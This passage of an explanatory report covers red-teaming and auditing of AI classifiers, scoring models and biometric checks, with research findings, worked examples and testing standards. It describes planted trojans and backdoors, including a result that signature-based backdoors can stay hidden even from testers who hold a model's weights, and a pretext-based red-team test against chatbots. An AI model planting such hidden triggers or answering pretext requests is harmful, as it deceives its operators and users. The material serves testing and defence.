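| Object | 31–43% | 3%, 76%, 85%, 88% |

The four style results average 12.5%, exactly the rate expected from guessing. The 3% result, for an apple, is well below that, so FEUD's images must have steered people towards a wrong answer. The main lesson for a red team is that the same tool can be very good at finding one flaw and useless for another, which an average over all 12 would hide.

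Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Casper's group point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. IARPA's evaluators used language models to test whether weaker links are harder to detect, and got mixed results. In one set of models, most detectors did almost as well on weak trojans as on strong ones. In another, four detectors that had been perfect on strong trojans varied widely on 12 models with weaker ones, and the worst did little better than guessing.

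Later experiments with planted flaws have used automated testers. For *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 object-recognition models, each with a planted dependence on something irrelevant. One bird detector, for example, scored birds higher on beaches. An AI agent proposed an explanation of each model's behaviour, generated pictures to test it, and started again if the results didn't fit. On real models, the agent found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians.

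Li's group then built ten models with two planted dependencies each. When a model needed both features at once, the agent found both in four cases out of five. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A human team with a deadline could easily do the same, and the owner would then fix one flaw and assume there were no others.

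Tests with planted flaws can also measure false alarms. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) used driving scenes built so that it was known which objects should affect a car's plan. One method flagged any object that strongly influenced the plan. It caught most of the irrelevant objects, but only 34% of the objects it flagged were irrelevant. The rest included vehicles cutting into the lane, which should influence the plan.

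Such a test is fair only if the tester can't spot the flaw some other way. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could only submit inputs and run calculations to search for planted flaws. The researchers checked beforehand that all 32 models answered in the same form with or without a flaw, so that an odd error message couldn't reveal one.

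### Different instructions and different testers

A red team's results also depend on who its members are and what they are told to look for. Two studies, both on generative models, have measured these effects.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found that their instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions, varying which harms they named and how precisely, which gave 45 versions. One language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five target models, and another model judged the responses.

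Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Naming the harm more precisely lowered the success rate for threats to people's autonomy, from 19.2% with the vaguest wording to 15.3% with the most precise, but raised it for psychological harm, from 20.7% to 22.7%.

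The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about precision, because Feffer's group didn't add or remove examples and definitions themselves. These came with the original five sets of instructions, which differed in other ways too. All the attackers were also AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. Still, the group's conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" hardly depends on the exact figures.

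The choice of attacker can even reverse a ranking. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) had seven language models each write 1,000 questions meant to provoke offensive remarks about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked like the least fair chatbot across all seven attackers combined, but a developer using only Mistral-7B as the attacker would have ranked Llama3-8B the fairest. Zollo's group recommend using several red-teaming methods together.

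The percentages don't apply to classifiers. A spam filter doesn't refuse requests, so we have no reason to expect a definition of harm to affect it as it affects a chatbot. Zollo's group also point out that a classifier's fairness is easier to measure because its outputs often correspond directly to decisions, such as who gets a loan.

The limits on what testers can conclude do carry over. A team told to look for missed spam will probably not report that the filter blocks invoices. Rankings can reverse too. Suppose one team disguises suspicious words and another hides the message in a picture, and each sends 100 spam messages to two filters:

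| | Missed by filter A | Missed by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised words | 10 | 30 |
| Message in a picture | 40 | 5 |

The team that disguised words would recommend filter A, and the team that used pictures would recommend filter B. A buyer can reduce this problem by running both teams' messages through both filters. But if a team developed its messages by trial and error on filter A, those messages will tend to make A look worse.

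### When experts disagree about the right answer

Two radiologists who disagree about whether an X-ray shows disease may be able to settle the question with a biopsy or by seeing how the patient does. More information may not help two moderators who disagree about whether a joke is hateful, because they may agree about what the joke means but disagree about what counts as hateful. As with fairness, somebody has to choose the criterion first.

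How a red team combines experts' opinions can change the result considerably. Suppose a red team alters 40 X-rays that show disease, and the classifier now calls all 40 healthy. Three radiologists, who don't know the classifier's answers, read the altered images. All three still see disease in 28, two see it in 5, one sees it in 3, and none see it in 4. The classifier has failed on 28 images if all three radiologists must see disease, 33 if two are enough, and 36 if one is enough. The 28 are safe to report as failures. The 8 that split the radiologists are better reported separately, because calling them failures or successes would hide the doubt.

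A red team is especially likely to run into such cases, because it pushes inputs towards the boundary between categories, where experts disagree most. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found something similar with language models. They applied eight automated methods of judging attacks to the same 1,040 responses. All eight agreed on 928 of them (89%), but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 responses that a human had labelled as successful attacks.

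As a result, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older of two models as more vulnerable, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Another judge rated the newer model as more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the two models, but one researcher produced all of those labels, and Wan's group treats them as a reference, not as the truth.

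Errors in the labels also limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If 2% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail 2% of the time. A hospital that wants to confirm a failure rate of 1% needs more accurate labels first, because adding X-rays with the same rate of label errors would not correct the result.

### What testers can conclude with different access

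Testers who see only a system's outputs can still prove that a failure exists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that such black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. Besides individual errors, outputs can reveal irrelevant cues that a classifier relies on, such as backgrounds. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that finds these cues using only the classifier's output probabilities.

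Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the position in their title. The two views are compatible, since something can be necessary without being enough. Which kind of further access matters depends on what the testers want to establish:

| What testers have | Can they show that a failure exists? | Can they estimate how common failures are? | Can they show that none remains? |
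|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs they choose | Yes | No | No |
| Outputs for a random sample of real inputs, with reliable labels | Yes, if the sample contains one | Yes, within a margin of error | No |
| The model's weights | Yes, often with less searching | Not without a sample of real inputs | Only for a precisely stated property, usually of a small model |

The table shows that a team with complete access to a lender's model may know less about its error rate than an outsider with 300 randomly chosen applications and their correct outcomes, because the error rate depends on who applies for loans, and the team can't learn that from the weights.

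Testers who have a model's weights can sometimes prove that it has no failures of a particular kind, as with the two-input fraud model. Researchers have also verified properties of small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large to verify. Without the weights, testers would have to try a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of inputs to prove that no such failure exists.

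Mathematical results show that testing can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that someone can plant a backdoor in any type of model so that no efficient test of its outputs can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The method uses digital signatures, so finding the trigger by trial and error would be like forging a signature.

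Testers who can read the weights might spot the code that checks the signature. For one type of model, though, Goldwasser's group proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. A bank that buys such a model from a supplier it doesn't trust could give a red team everything it has and still not learn whether the model is safe to use.

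## Standards for planning, running and reporting a test

There is not yet an international standard for red-teaming an AI system such as a bank's fraud model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are jointly writing one, TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*). They registered the project on 15 April 2025. Standards catalogues still list it at stage 20.00, which means only that a committee has added it to its work programme; published documents are at stage 60.

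Only a short scope is public. It describes the document as "technology-agnostic guidance" for "all types of AI systems", so the document should cover a fraud model or a robot arm as well as a chatbot. The scope lists definitions, ways to identify risks and attack vectors (the routes an attacker could take), methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. Guidance this general may not have much detail about any one technology, so it is hard to tell how useful it will be to the bank.

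### Red-teaming as software testing

The closest finished document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which applies an older series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The first four parts of that series cover concepts, test processes, documentation and test design techniques. The AI document requires testers to follow the parts on processes and documentation. The red-teaming document will be looser, with methods that follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate". ISO/IEC gave that work to a joint group from their AI and software engineering committees, which helps explain the connection to 29119.

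In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Requirements normally bind only companies that claim to follow the standard or have signed a contract that obliges them to. Part 2 contains both requirements and guidance. The scope of the red-teaming document mentions only guidance, so the finished version will probably contain no requirements.

Part 2 bases testing on risk. Suppose a lender lists two risks: applicants may hide debts, and the model may misjudge pensioners. The lender estimates how likely each is and how much harm it would do, then chooses tests, starting with the more serious risk. For pensioners, it might check whether the training data include enough of them, then test the model alone, then the whole system, including the software that reads pension statements.

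This works for risks already identified, but a lender also hires a red team to find new ones. The 29119 series also allows unscripted testing, in which testers decide what to try as they go. The lender can plan the time, limits and records of an exercise without planning each attempt, and add whatever the team finds to its list of risks.

ISO/IEC also define "static testing" as examining a system without running it. The compliance officer in the Texas example, who only read a model's documentation, was testing the model in this sense. A Texas court wouldn't have to accept that definition, but a company's lawyers might well cite it.

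Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), went further in treating AI as ordinary software. In their November 2024 post, *AI Red Teaming*, they described red-teaming as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Spring and Bawa argued that TEVV for AI belongs within the TEVV that software engineers have practised for more than four decades.

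They pointed out that ordinary software can also be dangerous and unpredictable. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The fault appeared only when operations happened in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce.

The argument is convincing about how to organise a test but less so about how to judge the result. It also uses the example of automatic brakes, where the engineers running the test know that the car should stop for a pedestrian. But a lender can't learn from experience with other software whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

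Spring and Bawa also defined AI red-teaming as "third-party" evaluation. Taken literally, this definition excludes the tests that Microsoft's AI Red Team runs on Microsoft's own products. Spring and Bawa gave no reason for the restriction, and few companies use the term that way.

### European security standards

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a finished standard from a European standards body. Developers must test a model or system as part of a security assessment before releasing it. The organisation that installs it must then test it, with the developers' help, before putting it into use. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't require them. The standard never mentions red-teaming, and a company could probably satisfy the testing requirement by running a stored set of attacks.

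ETSI also requires developers and operators to reconsider the threats to a system whenever somebody adds or changes a setting, a rule that suits classifiers well. In the earlier example, the company would have had to reassess what attackers could do after its manager raised the phishing detector's lower threshold. However, ETSI only recommends repeating the security tests after a major update.

The ETSI standard's scope "includes" systems that use deep neural networks. This wording leaves some doubt about the simpler statistical models that many lenders use, although the standard's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover them.

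ETSI's standard has no legal force by itself. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption doesn't make it law, and Estonia's catalogue entry for it lists no related EU directive or regulation.

A draft standard from CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), may eventually matter more to a European lender. It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and supports the part of Article 15 of the EU's AI Act that requires high-risk systems to withstand attack. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The catalogue lists a publication date of 12 January 2027, nearly eleven months before those requirements apply to lenders.

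The draft treats adversarial testing and red-team testing separately, whereas one annex to the Act lists red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing. It has clauses on what testers assume the attacker knows, on acceptance criteria and on documentation. Most of its countermeasures concern attacks such as poisoning and evasion, so it isn't written around prompts. But the clause on red-team testing takes up less than a page. Like that part of Article 15, the draft covers only interference by outsiders, not bias.

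### Testing with fake faces and fingerprints

Biometrics has a much more developed standard. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), or 30107-3, covers tests of systems meant to detect fake faces, fingerprints and similar tricks. A "presentation attack" means showing something to the sensor to interfere with the system, as people did when they wore masks for ID.me's face checks. The detector classifies each presentation as genuine or an attack.

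ISO/IEC define an error rate for each kind of mistake. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the classifier accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. Testers need to report both at the same threshold, because a system that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero.

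A "type" here means a recipe. Silicone masks of ten different people, all made in the same way, belong to one type. Suppose testers try four types of attack on a bank's face check:

| Attack | Attempts | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Video on a tablet | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Paper mask | 180 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Silicone mask | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |

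The bank could truthfully advertise that its system stopped 97.8% of attacks, but a thief with a silicone mask would get in more often than not. The average success rate for attacks was only 2.2%, mainly because silicone masks are expensive and the testers used them for only 20 attempts. If the testers had used each type of attack equally often, and each type had succeeded as often as it did in the test, the average would have been 15.8%. The average therefore depends on the testers' budget as well as on the system.

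Twenty attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate for silicone masks could plausibly be anywhere from about 36%, which would still be alarming, to 81%. The uncertainty is greater if all 20 attempts used the same mask.

Suppose the system also rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine customers, a BPCER of 3%. The bank raises the threshold, and the silicone masks now succeed in only 4 of 20 attempts, but the system now rejects 180 genuine customers. The better threshold depends on what the system protects. Customers may accept an 18% rejection rate for a rare transfer of their savings, but probably not to check a balance.

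ISO/IEC give an example in which the system with the lower average detection rate is preferable. Testers present ten types of attack 100 times each. One system detects every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. Another detects 85% of each type. The first system is less secure, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get in every time. It becomes the better choice if the owner can prevent attackers from using that type, for instance by posting a guard who would notice a mask.

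Testing more types wouldn't produce a reliable average either. Fake fingerprints vary so much in mixture, thickness and temperature that ISO/IEC consider it easy to define tens of thousands of types. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and its error rates wouldn't apply to a new material. ISO/IEC conclude that an APCER above zero proves only that the type can succeed, and that another tester might achieve a higher or lower rate. Red teams face the same limit when they choose their own cases.

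The standard also groups attacks by "attack potential", a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The result at each level is the APCER of the most successful attack type. The bank's figure would be 1.5% for an attacker who has only a printer and a tablet, and 60% for one who can commission a silicone mask. The bank learns much more from these two figures than from the 2.2% figure.

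The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, so a red team would have to look beyond it for weaknesses elsewhere in the system.

### What the plan and the report should state

No single standard lists everything a red team should record about a non-generative system, but these documents and the research described earlier cover most of it. The table applies them to a bank's fraud model. "Biometric standard" means 30107-3, and "security standard" means ETSI's.

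| Item | Example entry | Required or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find ways to spend money from a stolen card, not estimate how often thieves succeed | Biometric standard requires the type of evaluation |
| System version | Model 4.2, blocking threshold 0.7, staff review of payments above $5,000 | Biometric standard requires it, with all settings |
| Threat model | A thief who can choose the shop, amount and time but can't change the account's history | Both standards require some form of it |
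| Access level | Testers see only "approved" or "declined" | Biometric standard requires it |
| Success criterion | The payment goes through and nobody reverses it within 24 hours | Biometric standard defines its own |
| Effort spent | Three testers, ten days, $1,200 in purchases | Researchers recommend recording time and money |
| Failed attempts | 412 of 430 payments, sorted by method | Biometric error rates depend on them |
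| Severity | Losses of up to $3,000 a card | Researchers recommend rating each finding |
| Repairs | New limit on repeated small payments, with one weakness still open | Security standard requires fixes where possible |
| Retest | The 18 successful payments and 100 new ones | Security standard recommends it after major updates |

The biometric standard applies only to tests of biometric systems, so the bank doesn't have to follow it, but most of its reporting rules would make sense for a fraud model. ISO/IEC require a report to describe the attack types, the system and its configuration, and how much the testers knew about its defences. The report must also state whether the attacker was an impostor, who wants to be recognised as someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid recognition. A spam filter's testers could similarly state whether they were trying to get spam delivered or legitimate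 messages blocked.

If a test has no attacker, the plan needs a range of conditions instead of a threat model. The plan for the warehouse's robot arm might list the lamps the warehouse can buy, the heights of its tables and the parcels it handles, along with the source of each range. This recommendation comes mainly from research on robots and aircraft.

Before testing starts, the team should set a success criterion and an acceptance criterion, which are easy to confuse. The success criterion defines when a single attempt has exposed a failure, while the acceptance criterion defines what overall result is good enough, such as "no method succeeds in more than 2% of attempts". Otherwise the testers may count a payment as a success even though the bank stopped it an hour later, or the bank may see a result of 4% and only then decide that 4% is acceptable.

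Readers need the number of failed attempts to calculate the success rate, but reports often leave it out because failures seem uninteresting. Eighteen approved payments are a 90% success rate after 20 attempts and a 0.09% rate after 20,000. Sorting the failures by method also shows what the team tested. If 400 of the 412 declined payments were for electronics, the report is weak evidence about gift cards.

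Effort matters for a similar reason, though Apruzzese's group found that researchers rarely report it. The bank might repair a weakness that took an afternoon to find before one that took three people ten days. ISO/IEC treat the tester's experience, knowledge and resources as significant when comparing results, and recording hours and expenses gives readers figures to compare.

ISO/IEC include severity in the risk analysis that precedes testing, but a team also has to rate the weaknesses it finds, and two assessors may rate the same one differently. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes existing methods for assessing AI security risks as immature and hard to reproduce under audit. It proposes fixed rules that turn engineering records into set levels of feasibility and impact, and tests them on frozen versions of five open-source projects. Assessors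 who apply these rules to the same records should reach the same rating, but that rating could still be wrong, for instance if the rules underestimate what a stolen card is worth.

The report also needs to cover weaknesses the developer can't fix. ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators to tell users. If the fraud model's supplier can't stop thieves from imitating a customer's usual purchases, the bank needs to know so it can add a check elsewhere.

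Publishing all this could help criminals. The biometric standard allows summary reports for wider circulation to leave out sensitive details, such as how to make an effective mask. The bank could therefore publish its error rates for each attack method without explaining how to beat its model, and keep the full report for the people who have to repair it.

### What testers of scoring models must work out themselves

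ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which is also unfinished, covers systems that take a text prompt and generate text. It will include red-teaming and build on the general red-teaming document. Testers of chatbots will eventually have both documents, but testers of scoring models may have only the general one unless another committee writes a companion for them.

A lender's testers could borrow the method of 30107-3, but they would first have to make their own list of attack types. The standard's annex classifies known attacks on biometric systems, so the testers would have to learn from fraud investigators what dishonest applicants do. Their list might include invented employers, edited payslips and debts moved to a lender that doesn't report them. They would also have to decide what an applicant could plausibly change.

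Next, the team needs a way to judge the results without knowing who would repay. For fraud, it can submit each application twice, once with the truth and once with the lie. If the model rejects the true version and approves the false one, the lie worked, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose the team does this with 50 applications for each method, all of which the model rejects in their true form:

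| Method | False versions approved |
|---|---|
| Invented employer | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Edited payslip | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Hidden debts | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The average of 22% would again hide the main problem. The second error rate is harder to adapt. If the lender starts demanding proof of all debts, some honest applicants will fail to provide it. The team should count them, which requires a sample of real applicants confirmed to be honest.

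Pairs of true and false applications can't show whether the model misjudges pensioners, because a pensioner who tells the truth has no false version to compare. The testers need repayment records or an agreed rule about which applicants the model should treat alike. But records can be wrong. ISO/IEC define "ground truth" as the value attached to a labelled example and note that it may not match the real world. For example, a lender's records might mark a repaid loan as unpaid because of a clerical error.

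The team also has to decide how bad each failure is. Few people would dispute that it is serious for a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions. Errors in loan decisions are easier to dispute, because a wrong approval costs the lender money and a wrong rejection may leave a family without a house. The lender has a financial reason to rate wrong approvals as more serious, so somebody who represents applicants should have a say in the ratings before testing starts.

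### AVISE and the search for a common tool

Some of this work is the same for every system, such as running the tests in order, saving the results and calculating error rates. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents open-source software meant to handle these shared tasks for many kinds of AI. A connector sends inputs to the system and collects its answers. An evaluator checks whether each answer shows a weakness, and a report generator produces a log of the tests with a summary. Each kind of system needs its own "pipeline", which sets out how to prepare, run, judge and report a test.

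The researchers describe only one test in detail, and it is for language models. In each of its 25 conversations, a user pretends to want help preventing a crime. One user, for example, claims to be a teacher whose students are making fake passports. The researchers ran the test on nine models, with and without a second language model that reworded the later messages. A third language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked its decisions by hand.

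With the rewording, the judge was right about 92% of the time. Without it, the judge flagged 60 answers as harmful, and the researchers disagreed with 44 of them. In the most extreme case, the judge marked Nemotron 3 Nano as failing 13 of 25 tests, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 70%. By the researchers' reading, it had failed two, or 8%. The interval allowed for the small number of tests but not for the judge's mistakes, so it made the result look more reliable than it was. Any report that includes a confidence interval should also state how often its judge was wrong.

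A lender could use the same design. The connector would submit applications, and the evaluator would compare the decisions on the true and false versions. That comparison is simple, so the evaluator should rarely make a mistake. But someone would still have to write the pipeline and the false applications, which is where most of the knowledge of lending is needed. Attack software is easier to find. Lempinen and colleagues list two older tools that work on more than language models, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit, though they describe the first as difficult to learn.

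AVISE lets users repeat a test many times, which makes sense for language models but could mislead a lender testing a scoring model. A scoring model usually gives the same application the same score, so submitting one application 300 times amounts to a single trial. The lender should submit 300 different applications instead.

A robot arm needs repeated trials, but AVISE's first connectors reach systems through software interfaces. In a warehouse test, someone would still have to put the parcel back in the bin after each trial.
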